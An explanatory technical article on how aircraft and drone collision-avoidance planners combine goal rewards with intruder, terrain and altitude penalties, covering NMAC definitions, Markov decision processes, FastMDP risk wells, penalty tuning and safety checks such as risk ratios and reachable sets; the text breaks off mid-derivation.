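# How aircraft collision-avoidance policies combine terrain, intruder and near-miss penalties, and how the result is checked for safety

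## Hazards, rewards and value functions in aircraft collision avoidance

An aircraft collision-avoidance system tracks nearby traffic, estimates whether two aircraft are about to come dangerously close, and selects a manoeuvre to keep them apart. The ownship is the aircraft that the system controls or advises, and the intruder is the aircraft to avoid. On an airliner, the system issues a resolution advisory (RA), an instruction such as "climb" or "do not descend" that the pilot follows. On a drone or an air taxi, an autopilot may carry out the manoeuvre directly. A common way to choose the manoeuvre is to score each candidate. The designer assigns a value to progress towards a goal, subtracts penalties for things that could go wrong, and has a computer find the manoeuvre with the best expected total. These include penalties for hitting the intruder and for hitting the ground while avoiding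 it, which can favour opposite manoeuvres.

Collision avoidance is the last of three layers of protection. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the first as strategic separation through airspace design and flight planning, such as the convention that eastbound aircraft fly at odd altitudes and westbound aircraft at even ones. The second is tactical separation, through air traffic controllers' instructions or, near an airfield with no control tower, through pilots keeping a lookout. Collision avoidance mostly acts in the final minute before an impact that the other layers have failed to prevent. *A Quantitatively Derived NMAC Analog for Smaller Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Weinert, Alvarez and colleagues) traces a time horizon of 15 to 60 seconds back to proposals from the 1950s. Two collision avoidance systems are international standards. TCAS,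 the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, applies hand-written rules. Its successor, ACAS X, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, is a family of systems whose designers obtained the decision logic by optimisation.

A one-minute horizon affects how the policy scores manoeuvres. Climbing a few hundred feet has almost no effect on an airliner's progress towards a destination two hours away, so nearly every manoeuvre has the same goal value and the choice depends on the penalties. For an air taxi a minute or two from its landing pad, a turn away from traffic can add substantially to the trip, and the ground is close.

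### The hazards

Each of four events carries a penalty in at least one system. A mid-air collision is physical contact between two aircraft in flight. A near mid-air collision (NMAC) is a pass closer than a set distance, which in ACAS X means less than 500 ft horizontally and less than 100 ft vertically at the same time. A terrain strike is contact with the ground, a building or another fixed obstacle. A minimum-altitude breach is flight below a set height, which designers penalise even when the aircraft hits nothing.

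Bertram, Wei and Zambreno (2022), in *A Fast Markov Decision Process-Based Algorithm for Collision Avoidance*, list terrain and buildings, as well as other aircraft, among the hazards an air taxi must avoid. They expect air taxis to fly at similar altitudes to one another and lower than commercial traffic. Weinert and colleagues cite a 1985 survey of helicopter operations that already noted that flying low restricts the available manoeuvres and adds the risk of manoeuvring into an obstacle.

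Loss of separation is less serious than an NMAC. It is a breach of a larger spacing standard, which depends on the airspace. Bertram and colleagues set it at 926 m, half a nautical mile, for air taxis. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method*, set it at 10 km for en-route aircraft on the same flight level. Research on drones often uses a related standard called "well clear", which includes time as well as distance. *Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay* (2025) counts a loss of well clear when the projected horizontal miss distance is 4,000 ft or less, the vertical separation is 450 ft or less, and the aircraft are roughly 35 seconds or less from meeting.

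### Why a near miss stands in for a collision

Collisions are too rare to provide useful statistics. Katz and colleagues put the rate for jet transports at about one in every 650 million flight hours, and even for general aviation in the United States at about one in 4 million. Near mid-air collisions (NMACs) are more frequent, so they provide more data. They are also much easier to simulate, because a simulator needs only the distance between two points to detect one, whereas detecting a collision requires the shape and attitude of both aircraft.

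The substitution depends on how often an NMAC is a collision. According to Weinert and colleagues, the aviation community has long assumed at least ten NMACs for every collision, and a 2010 estimate using wireframe models of real aircraft put the probability of a collision given an NMAC lower still. A 2025 review by Katz and colleagues also puts this probability below 0.1.

Accounts differ on where the 500 ft and 100 ft came from. Vinogradov, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ID for separation provision and multi-agent navigation*, trace both numbers to a 1969 study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which relied on pilots' estimates of distance in about 4,500 near misses during 1968. In Weinert and colleagues' more detailed account, the study group used a single distance of 500 ft with no separate vertical limit, an FAA task force added the 100 ft in 1979, and the 500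 ft by 100 ft cylinder first appeared in a 1983 safety study of TCAS. The main consideration in 1983 was the size of the aircraft that would carry TCAS. Nobody derived the volume from a collision probability in either account, and Weinert and colleagues found no technical justification for its five-to-one shape.

Other researchers have changed the limits to suit their simulations, sometimes only slightly. *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control* (2021), a drone study, keeps the 500 ft horizontal limit and raises the vertical limit to 120 ft.

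| Setting | Horizontal limit | Vertical limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X for crewed aircraft | 500 ft (152 m) | 100 ft (30 m) | Katz and colleagues, 2025 review |
| Drone simulation, 2021 | 500 ft (152 m) | 120 ft (37 m) | *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control* |
| Air-taxi simulation, 2022 | 150 m | None (two-dimensional) | Bertram and colleagues |
| En-route learning study, 2025 | 200 m | Same flight level | Li and colleagues |
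| Small drones, smallest candidate | 50 ft (15 m) | 15 ft (5 m) | Weinert and colleagues |
| FAA incident reporting | 500 ft (152 m) | No separate limit | Weinert and colleagues |

An NMAC count based on one row's definition is a poor guide to the count another row would give. The ACAS X cylinder has more than 600 times the volume of the small-drone one. Vinogradov and colleagues argue that, for drones with a wingspan of a metre or less, the larger volume overstates the danger and so understates how many aircraft the airspace can hold. Weinert and colleagues defined the small-drone cylinder by reversing the usual order. They first fixed the chance of a collision at no more than about one in ten, then looked for the smallest cylinder that met that limit.

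### Markov decision processes and the value function

To score a manoeuvre, a designer needs a model of what may happen next. The usual choice is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step decisions. Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories*, write it as five parts, $(S, A, T, R, \gamma)$:

- $S$ is the set of states. A state $s$ typically holds the relative position and the speeds of the ownship and the intruder.
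- $A$ is the set of actions, here the available manoeuvres, including no manoeuvre at all.
- $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. It covers things like an intruder's unpredictable turns.
- $R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. A penalty is a negative reward.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, usually between 0 and 1, by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay.

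"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. If past information matters, such as the advisory the pilot is already following, the designer adds it to the state.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Its value function is the expected total of discounted rewards from each state onwards, provided the aircraft keeps to the policy. The highest achievable value, $V^*(s)$, satisfies the Bellman equation:

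$$V^*(s) = \max_{a \in A} \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s' \in S} T(s,a,s')\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

The sum is the average value of the states that action $a$ might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. The bracket, usually written $Q^*(s,a)$, is the immediate reward of $a$ plus the discounted value of what follows. The $\max$ takes the largest of these values over all actions, and the optimal policy takes the action that gives it.

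The equation defines each value in terms of the values one step later. For an encounter with a fixed end, the computer starts at the moment of closest approach, where the value is just the penalty, if there is one. It then works backwards one step at a time until it has covered the whole encounter. For problems without a natural end, it starts from a guess and applies the equation repeatedly until the values settle, a procedure called value iteration.

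The choice of discount factor and state variables affects safety before anyone sets a penalty. Li and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.99, so a collision or reward 60 steps ahead counts for only about 55% of its full weight. If the state records altitude relative to the intruder but not height above the ground, the model gives the same value to a descent at 10,000 ft and a descent at 300 ft, and no terrain penalty can correct that. Adding height above the ground makes a stored table much larger, because the table needs an entry for every combination of values. The logic that Katz and colleagues built in 2022 for speed advisories has seven state variables, and their grids give more than ten billion states. Ten bands of height above terrain would make that more than a hundred billion.

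### One score, and what its penalties permit

With the hazards and the model in place, the generic composite objective for a manoeuvre $a$ is its goal value minus its weighted penalties:

$$\text{Score}(a) = V_{\text{goal}}(a) - \sum_i L_i \, p_i(a)$$

Here $V_{\text{goal}}(a)$ is the expected goal value after the manoeuvre, $i$ runs over the penalised events, $p_i(a)$ is the probability that event $i$ follows, and $L_i$ is its penalty. The formula is a simplified $Q^*$ that omits discounting and assumes each event happens at most once. Among real systems, FastMDP, the planner of Bertram and colleagues, subtracts only the largest intruder penalty instead of the sum, and ACAS X has a penalty for issuing alerts in place of an air taxi's reward for arriving.

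Li and colleagues call a sum of this sort a "composite objective". Reaching the waypoint adds 1. Each time step inside the NMAC distance subtracts 1 for each intruder involved, and each step outside that distance but inside the 10 km separation standard subtracts 0.5. Further terms cover distance from the waypoint, delay and leaving the sector. Their problem statement treats the separation standard as a hard constraint, which no amount of reward can offset. Before training, they replaced this constraint with the 0.5 penalty to let the learning system explore more freely, and kept only the aircraft's performance and the range of flight levels as hard limits.

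What softening gives away follows from a short calculation. Suppose manoeuvre B brings $G$ more goal value than manoeuvre A, but adds probability $p$ of an event with penalty $L$, and the two are otherwise equal. Then

$$\text{Score}(B) - \text{Score}(A) = G - pL$$

and the policy chooses B whenever $G > pL$, or equivalently whenever $p < G/L$. With $G = 1$ and $L = 1{,}000$, it accepts any added risk below 1 in 1,000. If B is a shortcut worth only 0.01, the limit drops to 1 in 100,000.

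A penalty therefore sets how much risk the policy will accept for a given gain, but it doesn't prohibit any action. Only the ratio $G/L$ matters, because doubling every reward and penalty leaves the policy unchanged, so a penalty of 1,000 is meaningful only relative to the value of the goal. The limit on acceptable risk also applies to each choice separately. A fleet that makes 1,000 flights, each with one choice that carries a risk just under 1 in 1,000, should expect about one event, even if the optimiser works correctly every time. Discounting also changes the limit. If the event lies 60 steps further off than the gain, a discount factor of 0.99 raises the acceptable risk from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.8 in 1,000.

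The relative sizes of the penalties likewise determine how the policy trades one hazard against another. If an NMAC and a terrain strike each carry a penalty of 1,000, the policy treats a 1% chance of one as equally bad as a 1% chance of the other. But at most about one NMAC in ten is a collision, while every terrain strike is an impact. A designer who regards hitting an aircraft and hitting a hill as equally bad, and who penalises NMACs only as a stand-in for collisions, should therefore make the terrain penalty at least ten times the NMAC penalty, because equal penalties would send aircraft towards the ground too readily.

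An infinite penalty for an NMAC would break the scoring. In a model with random motion, nearly every manoeuvre carries some chance of an NMAC, so nearly every score would be minus infinity and the computer could not rank most manoeuvres. A designer who wants an absolute prohibition has to impose it outside the sum, for instance by capping $p$ or removing certain manoeuvres before scoring.

### Risk ratio and encounter models

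Developers test how well a finished policy keeps aircraft apart by running it through simulated encounters. The risk ratio is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it, over the same encounters. A lower ratio is safer, and a ratio of 1 means the system has no effect. In 2022, Katz and colleagues reported that the International Civil Aviation Organization's targets were 0.18 against an intruder without a collision-avoidance system and 0.04 against one with such a system.

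An encounter model is a statistical model of how aircraft move when close together, and a simulator uses it to generate the test encounters. Such models, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Uncorrelated encounter model of the National Airspace System version 1.0* (2008), cover situations that may arise once normal separation has failed. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) describe work at the laboratory that drew on 427,367 encounters from 134 radar sites.

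Multiplying a risk ratio by the chance that an NMAC is a collision converts it back to collision risk. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023) does this for a drone standard that requires a risk ratio of 0.30 against certain crewed aircraft, and gets between 0.00018 and 0.0003. That implies that about one NMAC in a thousand, or slightly fewer, is a collision, far below the traditional one in ten. The conversion assumes that the NMACs a system fails to prevent are as likely to be collisions as the ones that would have happened without it. They may not be, since a system that turned direct hits into passes at 400 ft would save lives without changing the NMAC count.

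Some studies compare collisions directly. *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (2023), an air-taxi simulation, defines a collision as a horizontal distance under 10 m and bases its risk ratio on estimated collisions, so its figures should not be compared with the NMAC ratios of ACAS X. Neither kind of ratio counts crashes into terrain, so a test would record a success if the ownship avoided an NMAC by diving beneath an intruder but then hit a hillside.

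## Air taxis in open airspace: a goal reward against intruder penalties

A stored table of values suits an encounter between two aircraft high above the ground. An air taxi over a city may have to consider a dozen intruders at once and its own destination, which would make the table far too large. FastMDP, the planner of Bertram and colleagues, doesn't use a table. At each decision it projects the ownship's possible manoeuvres up to a minute ahead, computes the value of the positions they lead to, and selects the manoeuvre with the best result. Its computing time grows with the number of actions multiplied by the number of intruders and doesn't depend on the number of possible states.

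*Fast Online Exact Solutions for Deterministic MDPs with Sparse Rewards* (2018) introduced the method for problems with a few positive rewards, which it solved exactly, and left penalties to future work. Bertram and Wei (2018), in *Memoryless Exact Solutions for Deterministic MDPs with Sparse Rewards*, then removed the dependence on the size of the state space. Bertram's doctoral dissertation, *A new solution for Markov Decision Processes and its aerospace applications* (2020), covers penalties, but its treatment of them has a much weaker mathematical basis than its treatment of rewards.

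### What a goal is worth at a distance

The exact result holds only for MDPs in which each action has a single certain outcome, the distance between states can be measured, and the process ends when the aircraft collects a positive reward.

Suppose there is one goal with reward $r$. At the goal the aircraft collects $r$ and stops, so the value there is $r$. One step away there is nothing to collect yet, and the best action leads to the goal, so the Bellman equation gives $\gamma r$. Two steps away it gives $\gamma^2 r$, and in general

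$$V(s) = \gamma^{d(s)}\, r$$

where $d(s)$ is the smallest number of actions that takes the aircraft from $s$ to the goal. The value function is a peak at the goal that falls away exponentially on every side.

With several goals, the aircraft can collect only one, because the first ends the process. The value is therefore the largest of the separate peaks:

$$V^+(s) = \max_i \; \gamma^{d_i(s)}\, r_i$$

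With a discount of 0.999 per metre, a goal worth 200 at a distance of 3 km contributes about 9.9, and a goal worth 100 at 1 km contributes about 36.8, so the aircraft heads for the smaller, nearer one. Bertram and colleagues prove that the maximum of these discounted rewards satisfies the Bellman equation. The equation has only one solution, so the formula gives the optimal value without value iteration.

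The theorem measures distance in actions, whereas the algorithm uses the straight-line distance in metres. The two measures disagree when an aircraft is pointing away from its goal and has to turn round first. Measuring in metres also explains why the discount factor is so close to 1. Far from the goal, the differences in value between neighbouring positions can become too small for a computer to represent, so Bertram and colleagues advise choosing a discount factor that keeps them detectable. Here the discount factor mostly serves to create differences in value that guide the aircraft to its goal, and has little to do with a preference for arriving early.

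### Risk wells

Penalties don't form peaks the way rewards do, because when every action has a certain outcome, an aircraft can steer round a single bad state, and the state next to it loses almost no value. A planner that followed this model would let an aircraft pass one step away from another. In a model with random motion, the penalty would spread to nearby states by itself, because an aircraft there might drift into the bad state. FastMDP has no random motion, so its designers set the spread by hand.

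They call the result a risk well. It is a penalty of size $L_j$, centred on a hazard, which decays with distance and stops at a radius $R_j$:

$$P_j(s) = \begin{cases} -L_j\, \gamma_j^{\,d_j(s)} & \text{if } d_j(s) < R_j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The cut-off lets the aircraft ignore a hazard that is far enough away. Building the same shape from many small penalties would give a proper MDP, but the computation is too slow for the purpose. A single decaying penalty lets FastMDP reuse its fast method for goals.

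The algorithm then takes the worst single penalty and adds it to the goal value:

$$V^-(s) = \min_j P_j(s), \qquad V(s) = V^+(s) + V^-(s)$$

The proofs cover only $V^+$. When penalties are included, Bertram and colleagues call their solution "only an approximation of the true value function" and leave proofs for that case to future work.

The approximation fails when wells lie between the aircraft and its goal, because the goal term ignores them. An intruder 2 km ahead on the direct route doesn't change the score until one of the projected positions falls inside its well. FastMDP therefore reacts to traffic at the edge of a well and can't plan a detour around one further off. Bertram, Zambreno and Wei (2020) note in *Scalable FastMDP for Pre-departure Airspace Reservation and Strategic De-conflict* that the projection has to reach far enough for the aircraft to respond to that edge, and that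 a less manoeuvrable aircraft needs a longer one. An older technique, the potential field, also combines attraction to the goal with repulsion from hazards. The same authors describe it as fast but generally without guarantees of collision avoidance.

Taking only the worst penalty makes sense for a single intruder but is doubtful for several. FastMDP places several wells for each intruder, at positions it might occupy. The intruder can be at only one of them at any moment, so adding the penalties would count one aircraft several times. Two separate intruders, however, are both present. The 2020 paper lists typical settings of 200 for the goal reward, with a decay of 0.999 per metre, and 1,000 for the intruder penalty, with a decay of 0.97 per metre. With these settings, the penalty 200 m from one intruder is about 2.3. Midway between two intruders, 200 m from each, it is still 2.3, although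 either aircraft might turn towards the ownship. Adding the penalties would give 4.5.

### How close the score lets an intruder come

Suppose one manoeuvre brings the ownship 100 m closer to its goal but leaves it near an intruder, while another makes no progress but stays clear. FastMDP picks the first if the gain in goal value exceeds the penalty. This is the break-even rule with distance from the intruder in place of probability. Because the goal value is exponential in the distance to the goal, the gain from 100 m of progress depends heavily on how far away the goal is.

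| Distance to goal | Gain from 100 m of progress | Closest distance to the intruder that the gain justifies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 0.00095 | 300 m (the edge of the well) |
| 2 km | 2.8 | 192 m |
| 200 m | 17 | 133 m |

Far from the goal, the aircraft has little incentive to enter the well. The penalty just inside the edge is only 0.11, but that is more than a hundred times what the aircraft would gain by taking the shorter path. This deterrent weakens close to the landing pad, and for the last stretch the score favours a pass at 133 m, inside the 150 m that counts as an NMAC in the 2022 simulation. The pattern is a result of giving the goal an exponential value, not a deliberate safety policy, and it relaxes the separation where air taxis are most likely to converge.

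### The simulation and the 34 tuning runs

Bertram and colleagues tested FastMDP in a two-dimensional simulator that came from earlier research on air taxis. Yang and Wei, in *Scalable Multi-Agent Computational Guidance with Separation Assurance for Autonomous Urban Air Mobility*, describe a free-flight simulator from that research, in which aircraft choose their own routes instead of following fixed corridors. In the FastMDP tests, the aircraft could change only their bank angle, and random noise disturbed both bank and speed at every step. This noise violated the theorem's assumption that outcomes are certain, so even the goal term was an approximation. Traffic settled at 30 to 40 aircraft in the air. Each run covered 120,000 simulated seconds, about 33 hours, and the main comparisons used ten runs with different random seeds.

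FastMDP also has to estimate where each intruder will go. In this study, the planner simulated random turns by every intruder, by default in 5-second steps out to 20 seconds, and placed a risk well at each resulting position. The default radius of a well was 926 m, the separation standard.

That left eight settings to choose, including the size of the penalty. The authors made 26 runs that each changed one setting from its default, with a single random seed, and then 8 runs that combined promising values. They compared the runs on NMACs, losses of separation, arrivals per hour and computing time, and gave NMACs the most weight. Some of the settings made a noticeable difference:

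- The authors had expected a longer projection of the ownship's path to help, but it made things worse, and they came to prefer 30 or 45 seconds to the default of 60.
- They had also expected a benefit from a filter that discarded the intruder positions furthest from the intruder's own destination, but it did harm. In heavy traffic, aircraft often have to turn away from where they are going, so the discarded positions mattered.
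- Scoring a manoeuvre by the best position along its projected path was clearly inferior to using the mean or the sum.

The last result probably occurs because scoring a path by its best position ignores its worst one. A path that cuts through a well and comes out nearer the goal scores highly because of its final point. The 2020 pseudocode used this rule. It also started each manoeuvre's running maximum at zero, so every manoeuvre whose values were all negative received the same score, and an aircraft deep inside a well could not distinguish a slightly bad option from a terrible one.

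Bertram and colleagues found it hard to tell whether changing the intruder penalty from its default of 1,000, five times the goal reward of 200, made a significant difference. Values at or below 200 seemed to help modestly. At 100, more aircraft arrived per hour and there were more conflicts, which the researchers attribute to aircraft cutting corners near congested vertiports, the landing sites for air taxis. This fits the pattern in the table above. The researchers judged the extra risk undesirable and said they would favour a penalty of 200 or 500.

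The best-performing version, FastMDP-19, didn't match this preference. It came out ahead of FastMDP-31, the other candidate that went on to the ten-seed comparison. FastMDP-19 was run 19 in a series that changed one setting at a time, and its change was to switch off the filter, so it must have kept the default penalty of 1,000.

### What the comparison measured

The study compared FastMDP with two other planners, Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance (ORCA) and Monte Carlo tree search. ORCA doesn't use an MDP and tries to choose movements that can't conflict with those of other aircraft. Monte Carlo tree search samples many sequences of actions and estimates the average reward of each. Bertram and colleagues ran the tree search in three versions: one received the other aircraft's decisions as they made them, one assumed that intruders keep flying straight, and one assumed that they turn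 at random.

The tree search with perfect knowledge had the fewest NMACs per hour, and both FastMDP versions came close to it without that knowledge. ORCA and the straight-line tree search had higher rates, similar to each other, and the random-turn tree search had the highest. FastMDP-19 ran 4.7 times as fast as ORCA and 5.2 times as fast as the best tree search, but somewhat fewer aircraft reached their destinations per hour with it than with any of the tree searches.

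FastMDP and the random-turn tree search both assume that intruders turn at random, but they finished near opposite ends of the ranking, probably partly because they combine possible outcomes differently. Tree search averages over its samples, so a collision in one sample out of fifty lowers the score only a little. FastMDP keeps only the worst penalty well, so a single possible intruder position counts in full, however unlikely it is. This makes the aircraft more cautious, which would also explain why fewer of them arrived.

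The planners optimised different objectives, however. The tree search used +1 for an arrival, −1 for an NMAC, −0.5 for a loss of separation and a small fuel penalty, while FastMDP had its own goal reward and wells. Bertram and colleagues point out that the tree search had gone through similar tuning in earlier work. This makes the comparison fairer but doesn't separate the effect of the objective from that of the algorithm.

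Because they were tuned by outcome, the penalty of 1,000 and the goal reward of 200 are control settings that produced good behaviour with one level of traffic, one level of noise and one size of well. If any of these changes, the settings may need to change too. They don't imply that an NMAC is as bad as five lost arrivals, or that a one-in-five risk is acceptable, because FastMDP has no probability to multiply the penalty by. The FastMDP paper states that the tuning was for collision avoidance and did not aim for good behaviour in other phases, such as take-off and landing.

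Choosing a penalty this way is fine when theory can't supply one, but the evidence for safety then comes entirely from the test, and the optimality of the value function adds very little. The settings were chosen and tested in the same simulator. Using ten seeds guards against a lucky run, but it can't show whether the settings work only because of some peculiarity of the simulator.

### Penalising every position an intruder could reach

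A handful of random turns can leave out the dangerous one. *Safe and Scalable Real-Time Trajectory Planning Framework for Urban Air Mobility* (Taye, Valenti and colleagues, 2023) replaces them with a reachable set, a region meant to contain every position the intruder could reach within a time limit. The planner computes this region by simulating a few trajectories from randomly chosen actions and fitting an exponential bound on how fast any two of them can move apart. The bound overestimates this spread, so the region also includes some positions the intruder can't reach. Because the planner learns the bound from samples, the region is guaranteed to contain every reachable position only with high probability, not with certainty.

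The goal reward stays at 200, and the penalty inside the set is

$$-(100t + 500)$$

Taye and colleagues don't define $t$. In the earlier FastMDP settings, $t$ is the number of seconds ahead along the intruder's path. If it means the same here, the penalty grows from 500 at the present moment to 1,000 at five seconds, which is as far ahead as their plotted reachable sets extend. The heaviest penalty would then fall on the most distant and least certain positions, which fits poorly with their stated reason for the slope, to discourage aircraft from getting closer together. That reason would make sense if $t$ measured depth inside the set.

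According to the paper's theorem, an aircraft that knows the terrain and the current states and dynamics of nearby intruders can always choose an action guaranteed to keep it out of every unsafe region and take it to its goal. The 2024 journal version by Taye, Valenti and colleagues adds two assumptions, noise-free sensing and a fleet of identical aircraft. The proof relies on the claim that an aircraft can choose to avoid the unsafe regions if it knows where they are. But there may be no gap between the regions, and even if there is one, the planner may not take it, because a large enough goal value can outweigh the penalty.

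In simulation, no NMACs occurred with up to 8 aircraft. Some occurred with 16 or 32, all routed through the same central point as a stress test. Taye and colleagues attribute them mainly to how the MDP converts hard constraints into negative rewards. They tried two remedies. Action shielding removes every action with a negative total value before the planner chooses. Reward shaping adds a term based on the difference in value between the current state and the next.

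| Planner | Mean NMACs per run, 16 aircraft | Mean NMACs per run, 32 aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 1.36 | 9.96 |
| With shielding, 2023 version | 0.68 | 2.12 |
| With shielding, 2024 version | 1.40 | 2.61 |
| With reward shaping | 0.24 | 1.48 |

Each figure is a mean over 25 runs. At 32 aircraft, both remedies clearly beat the penalty alone. The paper ranks shaping above shielding, but the runs vary so much that the difference between them at 32 aircraft could easily be chance. It is also unclear why shaping helps, because one part of the added term, the value of the current state, is the same for every available action, and the rest favours next states that the planner already preferred.

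The two shielding rows differ partly because the aircraft responds differently when the shield removes every action. In the 2023 version, it could then command roll and flight-path angles of up to 180 degrees, which no air taxi carrying passengers could fly. The 2024 version limits these angles to 70 degrees, and NMACs rise. With 32 aircraft, shielding now reduces NMACs by 74%, although the abstract still gives 78.71%, which matches the older figure.

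Shielding permits an action if the goal value exceeds the penalty, so it is weaker than a hard constraint. If each penalty decays from a centre, as in the published pseudocode, and distances are in metres, the shield blocks positions within about 360 m of the centre of a penalty of 500 when the goal is 10 km away, but only within about 47 m when the goal is 500 m away. The stress test brought the aircraft together far from their destinations, where the shield is strictest. Even there, with 32 aircraft, the planner ran out of permitted actions only 0.13 times on average. If that average is per run, as the NMAC figures are, the shield had approved most of the actions that led to the remaining NMACs.

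If the assumptions behind a reachable set hold, an aircraft that stays outside it will not meet the intruder within the set's time limit. Using the set as a penalty discourages the aircraft from entering it but does not prevent it from doing so. The guarantee also covers only the period up to the time limit. Two aircraft flying head-on at the simulation's top speed of 70 m/s close 700 m in five seconds, so an aircraft can be clear of every set at one moment and have no safe manoeuvre left shortly afterwards.

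### Keeping the risk out of the sum

Other researchers turn these penalties into limits. *Safety Assured Online Guidance with Airborne Separation for Urban Air Mobility Operations*, by Wu, Yang and colleagues, keeps the tree search but caps the probability of losing separation. It models the uncertainty in each aircraft's position as a bell curve, combines two aircraft's curves into one for their relative position, and converts the cap into a fixed condition that the planner can check quickly. Unlike a penalty of 1,000, the cap has a meaning outside the simulator, but its accuracy depends on how well the bell curves describe the real uncertainty. The model also keeps all aircraft at one altitude and leaves out obstacles.

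*Verification and Validation of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2024) uses reachable sets only as a check. It computes every position a landing air taxi might occupy, given uncertainty in what its camera sees, and confirms that none overlaps with an intruder. The check includes no goal reward that could offset an overlap.

Two papers examine quantities that FastMDP's score leaves out or merges. *eVTOL Aircraft Energy Overhead Estimation under Conflict Resolution in High-Density Airspaces* (2026) addresses the battery energy that electric air taxis use to avoid conflicts, on which operators have had no quantitative guidance. FastMDP values only distance to the goal, so it scores a detour the same with a full battery as with a nearly empty one. *Decentralized Coordination of Autonomous Traffic Through Advanced Air Mobility Corridors* (2026) reports arrivals, journey time and the share of time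 in which aircraft are too close as separate figures, whereas a single total would let a gain in one hide a loss in another. In its single-corridor test with three aircraft, 99% succeeded and the aircraft were too close 1% of the time.

*PRREACH* (2025) comes closest to joining the two approaches. It uses reachable sets to calculate a drone's risk and keeps that risk under a bound during flight. It does not yet handle several causes of hazard at once or include terms that weigh risk against distance to the target, and the paper leaves both for later work.

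## Drones among New York buildings: adding obstacles and altitude limits

The air taxis in the 2022 FastMDP tests flew in two dimensions, and their only obstacles were each other. A drone flying between skyscrapers must also avoid the buildings and stay within permitted altitudes. Bertram, Zambreno and Wei (2023), in *Efficient Unmanned Aerial Systems Navigation with Collision Avoidance in Dense Urban Environments*, combine these constraints in a single score. They take the value of reaching a goal and subtract one penalty, which may come from another drone, a building or an altitude limit. They imagine that regulators might permit such flights for emergency services first.

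### A route first, then a score

FastMDP measures distance to the goal in a straight line, which is a poor guide in a city. A goal on the far side of a tower might be 100 m away in a straight line but 400 m by the shortest route a drone can fly. A drone following the straight-line value would head for the wall and could get stuck beside it, because every way round would first take it further from the goal.

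Bertram and colleagues therefore plan the route separately. They treat the buildings as holes in a large polygon and compute its medial axis, the set of points that are equally far from at least two walls. These points form a network of lines roughly down the middle of the streets. Each node has a radius equal to its distance from the nearest wall. Computing the network took about five hours, but they only had to do it once. They also stored the distances between all pairs of nodes, so a drone in flight can look up its next waypoint. As soon as the drone comes within a waypoint's radius, it heads for the next one, because the circle contains no buildings.

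The score always treats the next waypoint on this route as the goal. A waypoint a few hundred metres away has a much stronger pull than a distant landing pad. With the earlier FastMDP settings, each metre of progress towards the waypoint is worth between 0.1 and 0.2.

The network is two-dimensional, so routes pass between buildings and never over them, although a drone can still climb or descend to avoid traffic.

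### How the score combines its terms

At every time step, each drone chooses its action without knowing what the others will choose. The published pseudocode has these steps:

1. **Project each action forward.** The planner simulates the drone's motion under every available action, within its limits on turning and pitching. This gives a set of candidate states.
2. **Find the goal value.** At each candidate state, the waypoint contributes its reward, discounted by the straight-line distance to it.
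3. **Find the intruder penalties.** The planner places risk wells around each intruder's expected future position, which it works out from the intruder's current position and velocity.
4. **Find the building penalty.** The planner computes the signed distance to the nearest building, which is positive outside the building and negative inside. It then subtracts 5 m, which in effect makes every building 5 m larger on all sides. The penalty applies only where the result is negative.
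5. **Find the altitude penalty.** This applies below a minimum altitude or above a maximum one.
6. **Combine them.** The planner keeps the largest of the penalties and subtracts it from the goal value.
7. **Choose.** The drone takes the action that leads to the highest score.

With the penalties written as positive numbers, the score of a candidate state $s$ is

$$V(s) = r_g\,\gamma^{d_g} - \max\big(P_{\text{intruder}},\; P_{\text{building}},\; P_{\text{altitude}}\big)$$

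where $r_g$ is the waypoint's reward and $d_g$ the distance to it. The building penalty is $r_b\,\gamma^{d_b}$, where $d_b$ is the adjusted signed distance. Because $d_b$ is negative inside the margin, the penalty grows as the drone goes deeper.

### When one penalty hides another

The illustrative numbers below are for one candidate state. They include a separate decay factor for penalties, as in earlier FastMDP papers, although the 2023 pseudocode shows a single factor for everything.

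| Term | Size | Decay per metre | Distance | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 200 | 0.999 | 500 m | +121 |
| Intruder | 500 | 0.97 | 10 m | −369 |
| Building | 300 | 0.97 | 5 m inside the margin | −349 |

The intruder penalty is the larger of the two, so the score is 121 − 369, or about −247 using unrounded values. The score would be the same without the building. Subtracting both penalties would give −597.

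A point 5 m inside a building's 5 m margin is at the wall. Suppose a second action leaves the drone just as close to the intruder but well clear of the building and 1 m further from its waypoint. The planner chooses the first action, because only the metre of progress counts in the comparison. The building would affect the choice only if its penalty exceeded the intruder's, or if another action took the drone further from the intruder.

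The largest-penalty rule avoids counting a building twice if two overlapping polygons represent it, just as it avoids counting one intruder several times. But a drone and a wall are separate hazards, and avoiding one doesn't reduce the danger from the other.

Masking can also occur with published settings. In their 2020 paper on pre-departure planning, Bertram and colleagues modelled terrain as risk wells that they placed by hand. Terrain and intruders both carried a penalty of 1,000, but the terrain penalty decayed by a factor of 0.99 per metre instead of 0.97, so it reached much further. If a terrain well extends 100 m from its centre, the penalty at that distance is 366, and an intruder's penalty exceeds this only within 33 m of the centre of its own well. In general, an intruder affects the score near terrain only if the centre of its well is less than about a third as far away as the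 centre of the terrain well. The designers may have wanted aircraft to stay well clear of hills, but under the largest-penalty rule this setting also makes aircraft less responsive to traffic near the hills.

### What the proof covers

In 2022, Bertram and colleagues left proofs about penalties to future work. The 2023 study supplies some, for an MDP that contains only penalty regions, such as building footprints, in which an aircraft pays a fixed penalty $r$ for every step it spends inside. From outside a region, the best policy is to stay outside, which costs nothing. From inside, the best policy is to leave by the shortest way. An aircraft that needs $k$ steps to get out therefore has the value

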